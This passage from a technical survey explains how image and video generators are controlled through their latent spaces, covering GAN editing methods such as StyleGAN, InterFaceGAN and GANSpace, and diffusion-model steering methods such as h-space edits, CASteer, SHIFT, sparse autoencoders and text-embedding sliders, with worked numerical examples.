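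The results were unstable with one image per concept but consistent when the team averaged the codes of three. A single code also carries the pose, hair and lighting of its image, and averaging cancels some of that. The first subtraction is therefore a difference of means with three examples in each group. The same arithmetic on pixels gave only a noisy overlay of faces. The team also made a "turn" vector from the average codes of faces looking left and faces looking right. Adding portions of it to the codes of random faces reliably turned their heads.

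In another experiment, Radford and colleagues edited activations instead of codes. They drew boxes around 52 windows in generated bedrooms and fitted a simple classifier to predict whether a spot was part of a window from the activations of a late layer. They then switched off the 200 channels that counted as evidence for a window. New bedrooms mostly had no windows, and some had doors or mirrors where the windows had been.

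### StyleGAN's mapping network

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) argued in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* that drawing the code z from a fixed distribution, usually a Gaussian, makes some entanglement unavoidable. Suppose the training photos include women with all lengths of hair but no long-haired men. A Gaussian has no gap where the missing combination would be, so the generator has to fill that region with other faces. This bends the space, so a straight line that should change only hair length also changes gender.

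Their generator, StyleGAN, first passes z through an eight-layer mapping network, which outputs a second vector, w. Both vectors have 512 numbers. Training determines how the points w are distributed, so the corner of the space W for long-haired men can stay empty while both properties vary along straight lines. Karras and colleagues expected training to straighten W in this way because realistic images should be easier to generate from a disentangled representation.

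The rest of the network starts from a learned constant instead of a code, and w controls it at every layer. A linear map turns w into a scale s and an offset b for each channel, and the layer's activations x become

s · (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x) + b

The normalisation removes the effect of the previous layer's scale and offset, so each pair acts mainly on one layer. This lets different layers use different vectors w. When Karras and colleagues took the w for the earliest layers from a second face, its pose, face shape and glasses carried over. When they took only the w for the last layers from that face, mainly its colours carried over.

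### Perceptual path length

To test whether W is straighter than Z, Karras and colleagues measured how much an image changes along a path between two random codes. Perceptual path length is the average of

d( G(z(t)), G(z(t + ε)) ) / ε², with ε = 0.0001

where z(t) is the point a fraction t of the way along the path. The distance d compares the activations of an image classifier, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. This is close to the measure ‖Jv‖² introduced earlier, but with perceptual distance in place of squared pixel differences.

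Because d grows with the square of the change, the measure penalises detours and sudden jumps. If an image changes by 10 units at constant speed, the score is 10² = 100. If the same change happens entirely in the second half of the path, the speed is 20 for half the path, so the score is ½ × 20² = 200.

The table gives results for face generators. Separability measures how much uncertainty about 40 attributes remains after dividing the space with one flat boundary per attribute. Lower is better in both columns, and the best possible separability is 1.

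| Generator | Space | Path length | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Z | 412.0 | 10.78 |
| Traditional with mapping network | Z | 896.2 | 170.29 |
| Traditional with mapping network | W | 324.5 | 6.52 |
| StyleGAN without mapping network | Z | 283.5 | 9.88 |
| StyleGAN | W | 234.0 | 3.79 |

Adding a mapping network to the traditional generator made Z much more tangled and W less tangled, as the theory predicts. But StyleGAN already had a path length of 283.5 without the mapping network, so the network was not the main reason for its shorter paths. Much of that gain came from feeding random noise to each layer for details such as the placement of individual hairs. In one comparison, the noise cut path length in W from 446.2 to 200.5 and barely changed separability. The mapping network's clearer benefit is that it makes attributes easier to separate with a flat boundary.

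### InterFaceGAN

The InterFaceGAN method looks for such boundaries directly. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) generated 500,000 faces with Progressive GAN, a traditional generator, and used a classifier to score each one for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. For each attribute they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces. They used 70 per cent of these to train a linear support vector machine, which finds a flat boundary (a hyperplane) between the codes of the two groups. The edit direction n is the vector of length 1 perpendicular to the boundary, and nᵀz is the signed distance from the boundary to a face's code z.

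The boundaries correctly classified 95.6 to 100 per cent of the 6,000 faces held back from training. On the other 480,000, accuracy ranged from 75.3 per cent for age to 90.3 per cent for pose. Some of the drop comes from ambiguous cases such as middle-aged faces, which the classifier itself may label wrongly, so the higher figures apply only to clear examples.

Edits worked well near the boundary but distorted faces far from it. For a random z, the distance from the boundary, nᵀz, follows a standard Gaussian, so fewer than one in a million draws fall more than 5 from the boundary on either side. In the gender edits, faces moved beyond that distance no longer looked like the same person.

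The method also works for properties other than facial features. Shen and colleagues labelled 4,000 badly generated images by hand and used them to find a direction for image quality. Moving along this direction repaired some of the faults.

### Removing a side effect by projection

Many of these directions changed more than one attribute. Moving along the eyeglasses direction raised the eyeglasses score by 0.24 but shifted the gender score even more, by 0.37 towards male. In the training photos, people with glasses are more often old and male.

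This overlap is expected when the code is Gaussian. If the score for each attribute is proportional to nᵀz, the correlation between two scores equals the cosine similarity n₁ᵀn₂ of their directions. A generator that reproduces a correlation in the data must therefore have directions that are not perpendicular. In the generated faces, age and gender had a correlation of 0.42, which roughly matches the cosine similarity of 0.49 between their directions.

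Shen and colleagues remove the overlap by projection, replacing n₁ with

n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂) n₂

With suitable axes, the gender direction is (1, 0) and the age direction is (0.49, 0.87). An age edit of strength 2 then moves a face 0.98 along the gender direction. Removing the gender component by projection gives a new age direction, (0.49, 0.87) − 0.49 · (1, 0) = (0, 0.87), which doesn't move the face along the gender direction. The same edit now moves the face 1.52 along the original age direction instead of 2, so a user has to raise the strength to about 2.6 to compensate.

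The eyeglasses direction has a cosine of 0.52 with the gender direction and 0.38 with the age direction. Removing both side effects by subtracting 0.52 of the gender direction and 0.38 of the age direction would overcorrect, because those two directions also overlap each other. The correct amounts are about 0.44 and 0.16. In the team's example images, this kind of projection added glasses without changing age or gender.

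*InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) extended the comparison to StyleGAN. The directions in W were already almost perpendicular, and long-distance edits had fewer side effects than in Z, where turning a head far enough also changed the skin colour. But moving along the age direction in W still added eyeglasses, and projection couldn't remove them because the age and eyeglasses directions barely overlapped. W is not Gaussian, so the link between cosine and correlation no longer holds, and perpendicular directions don't prove that a space is disentangled.

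### Principal components

A labelled search can find only attributes for which a classifier exists. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) used principal component analysis (PCA), which needs no labels. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Applying PCA to z doesn't help, because a standard Gaussian varies equally in every direction. For StyleGAN, *GANSpace* therefore sampled a million values of z, computed w for each and ran PCA on the w vectors, which took about two minutes.

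The first 20 components contained all the large changes in viewpoint and shape, and the first 100 of the 512 accounted for 85 per cent of the variance. A person still has to look at what each component does and name it. Several components mixed properties, such as the second component for faces, which changed both head rotation and gender.

Härkönen and colleagues reduced this mixing by applying a component to only some layers. The second component, when applied to only the first three layers, rotated the head and changed little else. Another component, applied to only two middle layers, changed only hair colour.

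BigGAN, a large model that generates images of many kinds of objects, has no W. For this model the team ran PCA on the activations of the first layer and recorded each sample's position xⱼ along a component. They then found the direction u in the original latent space that minimises

Σⱼ ‖u xⱼ − zⱼ‖²

The resulting directions often worked across classes. A zoom direction found with pictures of huskies, for example, also zoomed in on other subjects.

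### Directions from the weights

*Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (Shen and Zhou, 2020) describes SeFa, short for semantic factorisation, which finds directions without generating any images. SeFa uses the first step of the generator, which is usually a linear map y = Az + b. Adding a·n to z changes y by a·An, whatever the starting point. The method therefore looks for the unit vectors n with the largest ‖An‖², which are the leading eigenvectors of AᵀA. For a matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), ‖An‖² is largest, at 5.24, when n is about (0.97, 0.23), and smallest, at 0.76, in the perpendicular direction.

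The calculation takes less than a second. *OptGAN* (2022) points out that it is almost the same as PCA on the weights, whereas GANSpace applies PCA to the latent vectors.

SeFa assumes that the directions causing large changes in the first step are also the meaningful ones, which is not always true. Shen and Zhou found no direction for eyeglasses in Progressive GAN. The closest match raised the eyeglasses score by 0.09 and the gender score by 0.55. They explain that adding glasses changes the image too little to meet the method's criterion.

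### Directions that a network can tell apart

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, looked for directions whose effects are easy to distinguish. They trained two things together, a matrix whose columns are candidate directions and a second network called the reconstructor. At each step the software draws a random code, picks a column k and a strength ε, and generates images before and after the edit. The reconstructor sees both images and guesses k and ε. Training minimises

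cross-entropy of the guess for k + 0.25 · |ε − guess for ε|

Adjusting the columns as well as the reconstructor favours directions with clearly different effects. The columns need a fixed length because otherwise they grow until each edit turns every image into nearly the same picture, which makes k trivial to guess.

Eleven assessors judged whether each direction had a consistent effect on a single property. The table gives the share that passed.

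| Model | Random directions | Single coordinates | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6% | 0% | 47% |
| Anime faces | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Celebrity faces | 29% | 22% | 30% |
| BigGAN | 19% | 66% | 69% |

The method was much better than the alternatives on the two simpler datasets, but hardly better than random directions on celebrity faces or than single coordinates on BigGAN. Its most useful result was a direction in BigGAN that turns the background white and leaves the object in place. Voynov and Babenko used it to generate images with the object already marked, then trained a network on them to find the main object in real photos. The network was competitive with other methods that use only image-level labels.

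### StyleSpace

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, worked with the per-channel values that StyleGAN computes from w, which are one step closer to the image. They studied StyleGAN's successor, StyleGAN2, which uses one scale per channel and no offset. Together these scales form a space called S, or StyleSpace. The table gives the DCI scores defined earlier, with 31 attributes of generated faces as the factors.

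| Space | Numbers per image | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 512 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 512 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 9,088 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

W and S are about equally informative, but a property is more likely to have its own channel in S. Changing one coordinate of W alters all the scales in the network.

To find channels that affect one part of a face, Wu and colleagues computed how strongly each channel affects each pixel. They did this for 1,000 images and compared the resulting maps with the output of a network that labels regions such as hair and mouth. Of the 6,048 channels that shape the image (the others affect only colour), 1,871 consistently acted on one region. Separate channels controlled whether an ear was visible, what shape it was and whether it had an earring.

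To find a channel for a given attribute, they took images that have it and expressed each channel's value as a number of standard deviations from its average over all generated images. They then ranked the channels by

|mean over the examples| / standard deviation over the examples

A channel with values of 2.5, 3 and 3.5 in three examples has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its score, the mean divided by the standard deviation, is 6. A channel with values of −1, 3 and 4 scores only about 0.8. The method is a difference of means that also gives higher scores to channels whose values are consistent across examples, then keeps only the highest-scoring channels.

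Ten to 30 examples were usually enough, whereas InterFaceGAN selects 20,000 for each attribute. When the search used 20 examples and only the channels that act on the relevant region, the top five candidates included a correct channel more than 92 per cent of the time. That test covered only sideburns, smiles and grey hair, and a person still has to check the five candidates.

StyleSpace Analysis used 1,000 examples per attribute and found a single-channel control for 16 of 26 attributes. The other ten included "young" and "chubby", which involve several visible changes. For the same amount of change in gender, grey hair or lipstick, StyleSpace edits changed other attributes less than GANSpace or InterFaceGAN edits.

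### Directions from text

In *StyleCLIP*, Patashnik, Wu and colleagues (2021) replaced example images with a written description. They used CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million captioned images to give matching images and texts similar vectors. They tried three methods, all using StyleGAN2.

| Method | Preparation | Time per edit |
|---|---|---|
| Optimise each image | none | 98 seconds |
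| Train a network for each prompt | 10–12 hours per prompt | 0.075 seconds |
| Compute one direction in S | 4 hours, once per generator | 0.072 seconds |

The first method searches for a w that minimises the CLIP distance between the generated image and the prompt. It also penalises moving far from the original code and, when the edit should keep the same person, changing the face's identity. The second trains a network, the mapper, to predict the required step from w. *Predict, Prevent, and Evaluate* (2021) argues that the mapper's loss does not distinguish an edit that changes only the requested property from one that also changes others.

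Although the mapper can compute a different step for each face, its steps for a given prompt had average cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.84. This suggests that one direction may be enough for many edits, and the third method computes such a direction in S:

1. Take a description and a neutral version, such as "a sports car" and "a car". Put each into 80 sentence templates, average their CLIP vectors, and subtract the neutral average from the other.
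2. Raise and lower each channel of S in 100 generated images, and measure how far the average change in CLIP's image vector points along the text difference.
3. Set channels below a threshold to zero and use the remaining values as the direction.

With a high threshold, the prompt "grey hair" changed only hair colour, while a lower threshold also added wrinkles and changed the shape of the face. A lower threshold can be better for a property such as age, which needs several of these changes together.

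The mapper did better on a prompt for a specific person's face, while the single direction did better at removing wrinkles without changing anything else. The methods also depend on what the generator and CLIP have learned. Patashnik and colleagues could turn tigers into lions but had less success turning tigers into wolves.

### Editing a real photograph

GAN inversion is the search for a code that reproduces a real photo. One approach adjusts a starting code until the generated image matches the photo. Another trains an encoder to predict the code in one pass. When Shen and colleagues tested inversion on Progressive GAN in 2019, it worked poorly, and photos of East Asian people tended to come back as Western faces. Inverting StyleGAN with a separate w for each layer worked much better. Researchers call the space of these combined codes W+, and with 18 layers it has 9,216 dimensions.

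Extra dimensions improve the match to a photo but make editing harder. Wu and colleagues inverted photos by optimisation in W, W+ and S. Reconstructions became more accurate in that order, while edits looked less natural. The likely reason is that thousands of free numbers can reproduce a photo through combinations that the mapping network never produces. The generator was not trained on such combinations, so a direction that works on ordinary codes can create artefacts when applied to them.

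As a compromise, Wu and colleagues trained an encoder for S and refined its output with only 50 steps of optimisation instead of a few thousand. In their examples, the resulting codes stayed close enough to ordinary ones to allow edits without visible artefacts. Shen, Yang and colleagues also tried avoiding inversion at editing time by generating pairs of faces before and after an edit and training an ordinary image-to-image network on them. The network can then edit a photo directly.

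### Limits inherited from the training data

Härkönen and colleagues found side effects that remained even when they restricted an edit to some layers. Making a car sportier put it on an open road, while making it more of a family car put it in woods or on city streets. They suggest that these backgrounds reflect marketing photos. Rotating a dog often opened its mouth, and a strong edit towards "male" seemed to place the person in front of a microphone.

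The team also describes "disallowed combinations", which the model does not produce. An edit that adds wrinkles to adults had no significant effect on a child's face. Make-up and lipstick edits had little or no effect on men, and combining the "masculine" edit with a younger age did not produce a masculine-looking boy.

These two kinds of failure probably need different fixes. If the generator can draw a sports car in a city, a better direction could separate the car from its background. If it has not learned to draw make-up on men, changing the direction won't help, and the model needs different training data or a design that more reliably combines properties it has already learned.

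## How are diffusion models for images and video controlled through their latents?

A diffusion model runs its denoising network many times to produce an image, and the image depends on several kinds of vectors, whereas a GAN computes an image from a single vector. At each step t, the network receives a noisy state xₜ, which consists of pixels or of latents from an autoencoder, such as Stable Diffusion's or a representation autoencoder. The network also receives a text embedding, a list of vectors that a text encoder computes from the prompt. Each layer computes hidden activations from these inputs, and the activations change from step to step.

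The initial noise in a diffusion model is the closest equivalent of a GAN's latent code. If the sampler adds no new randomness, this noise and the prompt together determine the image. But changing the noise directly to fit a description tends to distort the image or make the wrong edit, so most methods edit the model's activations or the text embedding instead.

### h-space

In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2023) edited the activations of a U-Net's bottleneck, the narrowest layer, which sits between its shrinking and enlarging stages. They call the space of these activations h-space and write hₜ for the activations at step t. An edit adds a vector Δhₜ to hₜ while the network's weights stay frozen. The later layers then produce a different noise prediction.

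Ordinary deterministic sampling uses the noise prediction ε twice:

xₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · Pₜ + Dₜ

Pₜ = (xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε) / √αₜ

Dₜ = √(1 − αₜ₋₁) · ε

The number αₜ measures how much of the clean image is present in the state, and it rises from near 0 to 1 during generation. Pₜ is the current guess at the finished image, and Dₜ puts back the right amount of noise for the next step. Kwon and colleagues' asymmetric reverse process uses the edited prediction in Pₜ but the original one in Dₜ:

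xₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · Pₜ(hₜ + Δhₜ) + Dₜ(hₜ)

They introduced the asymmetry because a change in both terms nearly cancels. If an edit shifts ε by Δε in both places, the next state changes by

( √(1 − αₜ₋₁) − √(αₜ₋₁/αₜ) · √(1 − αₜ) ) · Δε

Suppose αₜ is 0.5 and a small denoising step raises it to αₜ₋₁ = 0.5005. The first term in the brackets is then 0.7068 and the second is 0.7075, so their difference is −0.0007. Changing Pₜ alone leaves −0.7075, which is about a thousand times larger in magnitude.

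However, this calculation covers only one step. In ordinary sampling, the same small factor multiplies ε, and hundreds of such steps still turn noise into a picture, so a consistent symmetric shift could also add up. Kwon and colleagues found that shifting both terms left the image almost unchanged, but they tested this with random shifts. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that edits in h-space also work without the asymmetric process. The asymmetry therefore probably strengthens edits but isn't required for them.

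### Learning an edit and applying it to a photo

Kwon and colleagues train a small network to compute Δhₜ from hₜ and the step number. They start from two descriptions, such as "face" and "smiling face", and train the network so that the edit changes the CLIP vector of Pₜ in the same direction as the difference between the descriptions' CLIP vectors. A second loss term penalises large changes to the image. Training took about 20 minutes on three graphics processors, with 1,000 images.

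Editing a photo requires the starting noise from which the model would generate it. Running the deterministic sampler backwards recovers this noise almost perfectly, which avoids much of the difficulty of GAN inversion. The edit is then applied only during the early sampling steps, which determine the main content. Ordinary sampling follows, and adding a little random noise near the end improves image quality. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) still uses this three-stage process.

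Kwon and colleagues claim four properties for h-space:

- Homogeneity: the same Δh has the same effect on different images. Replacing each image's Δh with an average over 20 images gave almost identical results.
- Linearity: scaling Δh scales the change, and adding the vectors for several attributes combines their effects. Negative strengths also worked, although training had used only positive ones. (Memorised images in Stable Diffusion, by contrast, resist small edits and then change abruptly.)
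- Robustness: random vectors as long as a real edit produced realistic images with small changes. Random changes of comparable size to the noise prediction badly distorted the image.
- Consistency across steps: one vector, averaged over images and steps, worked nearly as well as a separate vector for each step.

The evidence for these properties is mostly example images, so it's hard to tell how often they fail. The user study is stronger evidence that the edits look good. Eighty participants compared h-space edits with edits from DiffusionCLIP, which fine-tunes the whole model for each edit. They preferred the h-space edits overall in 95 per cent of comparisons for ordinary face attributes, 77 per cent for churches, and 63 per cent for changes that take a face outside the training data, such as turning it into a Pixar character.

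The method seldom changed an image's overall style or objects away from the main subject. That may be a limit of these particular edits more than of h-space. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) used h-space in a latent diffusion model to guide style, and found that the activations for different artists stayed in separate clusters at every noise level it examined.

### Directions from components and Jacobians

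CLIP can only supply directions that someone has described in words. *Discovering Interpretable Directions* applied PCA to h-space, as GANSpace had done for StyleGAN, and found directions that work across images. It also used the Jacobian of the denoiser with respect to h to find directions specific to one image. The paper notes that h-space is not a complete latent code. The U-Net's skip connections carry detail around the bottleneck, so changing h leaves much of the information about an image in place.

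Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, returned to editing the noisy state xₜ, but used the bottleneck h to choose the direction. For a small step v in the state, the bottleneck changes by about Jv, where J is the Jacobian of h with respect to xₜ. They looked for the v of length 1 that maximises ‖Jv‖², then for the next best direction perpendicular to it, and so on. ‖Jv‖² is the measure of output change introduced earlier, with bottleneck activations in place of pixels. A change in brightness that hardly affects the bottleneck therefore scores low, even if it alters every pixel.

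These directions are local because J depends on the image and the step. A large edit in one straight line can leave the region where the direction works, so Park and colleagues make several small edits. Before each one, they carry the direction to the new point through the flatter h-space.

Matching similar local directions from different samples and averaging them gives a direction that works for many images. This works best at the start of generation, when a few strong directions dominate and largely agree between images, whereas later steps have many weaker directions. Edits at early steps changed coarse attributes, while edits at late steps changed fine detail.

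### Transformers and cross-attention

A diffusion transformer keeps the same number of tokens, at the same width, from block to block, so it has no narrow layer in the middle. Researchers who want to steer one have to choose among dozens of similar layers, and many have chosen the places where text influences the image.

In many models, text enters through cross-attention layers. For each patch of the image, such a layer computes a vector from the prompt and adds it to the patch's activation. Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025) use these vectors in *CASteer* to remove unwanted concepts. They generate images from pairs of prompts such as "a picture of a man, baroque style" and "a picture of a man", average the cross-attention outputs over all patches, and take the difference of means for each layer and denoising step. They use 50 pairs for concrete concepts such as Snoopy and 210 for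 abstract ones such as nudity.

A fixed edit strength would be too weak for some patches and too strong for others, so CASteer measures how much of the concept each patch contains. With s as the steering vector, scaled to length 1, and c as the cross-attention output, the edit is

c′ = c − β · max(⟨s, c⟩, 0) · s

For example, let s = (1, 0) and c = (3, 4). With β = 1, c′ is (0, 4), which has no component along s. Gaintseva and colleagues use β = 2, which gives (−3, 4), reversing the component while keeping the vector's length at 5. Without the maximum, the formula with β = 2 would also turn (−1, 4) into (1, 4), pushing a patch that doesn't contain the concept towards it.

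Gaintseva and colleagues also describe adding concepts, replacing objects and moving gradually between attributes. The version without the maximum is a plain matrix multiplication, so in some models they can build it into the weights and generate without extra computation.

### Steering FLUX with SHIFT

FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter image transformer, keeps text and image tokens in separate residual streams in its first group of blocks. The two streams exchange information through joint attention, and the model has no separate cross-attention layers. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) steers the text stream after a whole block has finished.

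They explain this choice with simple arithmetic. Suppose that, for a prompt without the concept, a text activation enters a block as 2 and the block adds 1, so it leaves as 3. With the concept, it enters as 5 and the block adds 2, so it leaves as 7. Replacing only what the block adds in the first case gives 2 + 2 = 4 instead of 7. Adding the difference between the final values gives 3 + (7 − 3) = 7, as intended. The match is exact only for the pair of prompts that supplied the difference, so an average over many pairs gives an approximation.

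SHIFT computes a separate direction for each text token and sets the strength to

strength = γ · c · p/(1 − p)

where γ is a constant and c is the cosine similarity between the prompt and the concept, limited to a range from 0 to some maximum. A linear classifier supplies p, the estimated probability that the current activations still contain the concept. The last factor is 1 at p = 0.5 and 9 at p = 0.9, and SHIFT caps it to avoid extreme edits. If the prompt has nothing to do with the concept, c is 0 and this edit disappears. SHIFT also steers the single vector that summarises the prompt for the whole network, using the same factor c.

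The table shows results for nudity removal on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. The numbers are counts of exposed body parts found by an automatic detector, not counts of images.

| Model | Method | Original | Steered | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CASteer | 646 | 7 | 18 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | SHIFT | 612 | 105 | 342 |
| FLUX.1 dev | SHIFT | 605 | 152 | 173 |

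More than half of the 646 detections for the unedited model were bellies, armpits and feet, so the totals overstate how much explicit content it produced. Detections in the more explicit categories still fell from 304 to 7 with CASteer. SHIFT's lead over other methods is large on schnell and small on dev. CASteer and SHIFT were run on different models, so the table can't show which is better.

Neither CASteer nor SHIFT changed ordinary images much. On everyday captions, CASteer's FID was 13.02, compared with 14.04 for the original model, and SHIFT's on schnell was 31.91, compared with 31.63 without it.

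Broader or smaller targets were harder to remove. When CASteer used one averaged vector to remove seven kinds of inappropriate content, the share of flagged images fell only from 48.9 to 25.6 per cent. SHIFT used a separate vector and c for each kind and reduced the share from 40.6 to 14.0 per cent on schnell. Keeping the vectors separate probably helped, although the difference in models makes this uncertain. In another test, SHIFT's strongest setting reduced the share of images with hats only from 90 to 48 per cent, and the share with glasses only from 93 to 52 per cent.

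Some of the vectors also transfer between models. Konovalova and colleagues ran FLUX.1 schnell, a faster version of the model, in four steps and dev in 28. Vectors from schnell reduced dev's detections to 156, close to the 152 with dev's own vectors. A single vector from the first step worked about as well as separate vectors for each step, which resembles the consistency that Kwon and colleagues found in h-space.

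These vectors suppress a concept only while they are in use, so someone who has the original weights can run the model without them. Konovalova and colleagues therefore present SHIFT as a tool for hosted services.

### Sparse autoencoders on image models

CASteer and SHIFT need pairs of prompts for each concept. A sparse autoencoder can instead produce thousands of candidate directions at once, but training one on an image transformer is difficult. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the variation in FLUX.1's activations lies in a few dozen directions. With standard training, more than 99 per cent of the autoencoder's dictionary entries were never active. Rescaling the activations so that every direction had equal variance cut this share to below 30 per cent.

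Many of the remaining entries were easy to interpret, and adding them to part of an image often had the expected effect, but only if the prompt was already related to the entry. For example, an entry for anime style changed the image for "A cartoon" but not for a prompt like "A person". Subtracting an entry could remove only small details. This is direct evidence that an interpretable feature may fail to control the output.

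Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the same concern and tested individual features on a larger scale in *D-Scope*. They trained 150 sparse autoencoders on two fast image transformers. For each feature, they collected the 64 image patches that activated it most strongly and averaged the patches' vectors from SigLIP 2, a network similar to CLIP. A user can then search the features with words. Subtracting the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress" can direct the search to the colour rather than the garment.

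The method then adds the chosen direction to the image tokens inside a mask around the object. On 1,000 test cases, the edited region matched the request more closely on average with every dictionary tested. With the subtracted search, the best dictionaries used one feature to achieve 78 to 86 per cent of the gain from a dense direction computed from images with and without the requested change. But the team chose the best strength for each case after seeing the scores, so a user would probably get smaller gains.

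Even with the mask, the edits changed parts of the image outside the object. Attention in later layers can spread an edit beyond its original area. The single-feature edits changed the surroundings slightly more than the dense direction did on the study's two SANA models, but less on the third model. In one example, doubling the strength nearly doubled the change outside the object without bringing the object closer to the request.

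Accurate reconstruction was also a poor guide to a dictionary's usefulness. One sparse autoencoder explained 99.97 per cent of the variance in the activations but used only 1.5 per cent of its entries. Only 0.5 per cent of the sampled entries had enough example patches to be searchable.

Most of this work treats each step separately or uses one dictionary for all steps. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a sparse autoencoder using the whole sequence of activations in Stable Diffusion 1.5. A linear model first predicts each activation from the one ten steps earlier. These predictions explain about 67 per cent of the variance, which may help explain why one steering vector can work at many steps. The autoencoder then learns from the first activation and the prediction errors. It explained 31 per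 cent of the variance in those errors, compared with 18 per cent for an autoencoder trained on the raw sequences. However, it explained less of the variance in the raw activations (47 per cent compared with 58). Its features are therefore better suited to finding when a change enters the image than to reproducing every activation.

### Sliders in the text embedding

The text embedding is the easiest of these places to edit, because the image network needs no changes at all. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, Ekin and Gandelsman (2026) turn a difference of means in this space into a slider:

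1. A language model writes contrasting prompts, such as "a shot of a young person" and "a shot of an old person".
2. The method averages the vectors of the words that express the difference, here "young" and "old", and subtracts one average from the other.
3. For a new prompt, the language model picks which words to steer. To age the subject of "a man in a park", it would pick "man".
4. A search generates about 14 images at different strengths and adjusts the strengths until neighbouring images look about equally different.

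As with any difference of means, the examples must not mix properties, or an age slider may also change gender. Steering every word in the prompt changed the rest of the picture too much, while steering only the first word had little effect.

In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) find directions in the same space without first describing a property. They generate many images from one prompt, such as "a picture of an elf", add noise to one, and have the model predict the clean image. They then compute how the embedding of "elf" would have to change to move this prediction towards a second image. Differences that the embedding can't control contribute nothing to the result. After 10,000 such comparisons, PCA or a sparse autoencoder extracts the main directions. One might produce Christmas helpers and another armoured warriors. In a test with simple shapes whose true factors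 were known, the method recovered 94 to 97 per cent of the relevant space, but for circles only 73 per cent of what it found was relevant.

### Instruction-driven editors

A single edit to an existing picture is often simpler with an editor such as FLUX.1 Kontext or Qwen-Image-Edit, which takes a picture and a written request. These editors follow instructions well, but words give little control over how much the picture changes, so several groups have added sliders. SliderEdit and Kontinuous Kontext use extra training to do this, while Ekin and Gandelsman add their text direction to the editor without training.

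The table compares these with other methods built on the ordinary image generator FLUX.1 dev. Edit success measures how much better the edited image matches the requested property, as scored by a vision-language model. Mismatch, explained below, is Ekin and Gandelsman's proposed measure of smoothness.

| Method | Base model | Extra training | Edit success (higher is better) | Mismatch (lower is better) |
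|---|---|---|---|---|
| SliderEdit | FLUX.1 Kontext | yes | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Ekin and Gandelsman | Qwen-Image-Edit | no | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Kontinuous Kontext | FLUX.1 Kontext | yes | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Ekin and Gandelsman | FLUX.1 dev | no | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Flux Slider | FLUX.1 dev | yes | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| SAEdit | FLUX.1 dev | yes | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| FluxSpace | FLUX.1 dev | no | 0.15 | 0.33 |

To compute the mismatch, Ekin and Gandelsman divide the slider into five steps. For each step they take its share pᵢ of the total change in the requested property and its share qᵢ of the total visual change, then compute

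½ · Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

With two steps, property shares of 80 and 20 per cent and visual shares of 50 and 50 per cent would give a mismatch of 0.3. The measure doesn't penalize abrupt changes, since a slider on which everything changes in a single jump scores a perfect 0. The methods with the lowest mismatch here also made the weakest edits, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a useful slider.

The base model seems to matter at least as much as the steering method. Ekin and Gandelsman's edit success rose from 0.38 to 0.63 when they switched from an image generator to an instruction-driven editor. The best results in the table all come from combining an editor with some form of internal control, so the two work well together.

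Latent control is most useful when the amount of change matters, as in ageing a face by small steps, or when the same adjustment has to apply to many images. It can also suppress a concept that the prompt only implies, as when CASteer removed Mickey Mouse from images of "a mouse from Disneyland". For a one-off change such as replacing a sofa, a written instruction requires less preparation. However, the table compares sliders only with one another, so a useful further test would compare them with plain instructions such as "make her slightly older".

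As with GANs, neither approach can easily produce what the underlying model can't generate. In one of Ekin and Gandelsman's examples, the model generated five fingers even when the prompt specified six, so a slider between five and six fingers wasn't possible.

### Latent actions in video

A direction in the text embedding also works for video. Ekin and Gandelsman used theirs to adjust facial expressions and cartoon style in clips from the video generator Wan2.1. They left out the automatic search for strengths because they knew of no good enough measure of how different two videos look.

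Such a direction sets a property for the whole clip. But an interactive video model, often called a world model, needs a control that can change at every frame, like the buttons of a game controller. Most videos come with no record of such inputs. Genie, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, learned its own controls from about 30,000 hours of unlabelled video of platform games.

During Genie's training, an encoder takes the frames so far and the next frame, and outputs a code called the latent action. A decoder then predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and this code alone. With a long enough code, the encoder could copy the whole next frame into it, but Genie allows only eight codes, or three bits per frame. The best use of three bits is to record what can't be predicted from the earlier frames, which in a platform game is often whether the character moves left, moves right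 or jumps.

During play, the encoder is no longer needed. The player picks one of the eight codes, and a separate model generates the next frame to match. The codes have no names, so the player has to try each one to learn what it does. Genie's frame generator predicts missing tokens and isn't a diffusion model, but a diffusion model can take the same kind of code as a condition.

Latent actions can also reduce the amount of labelled data needed to train a program to play a game. Genie used them to label videos of expert play in the game CoinRun, and trained a program to predict the expert's next latent action. The program then needed only about 200 examples with real button presses to match one trained on the true actions throughout.

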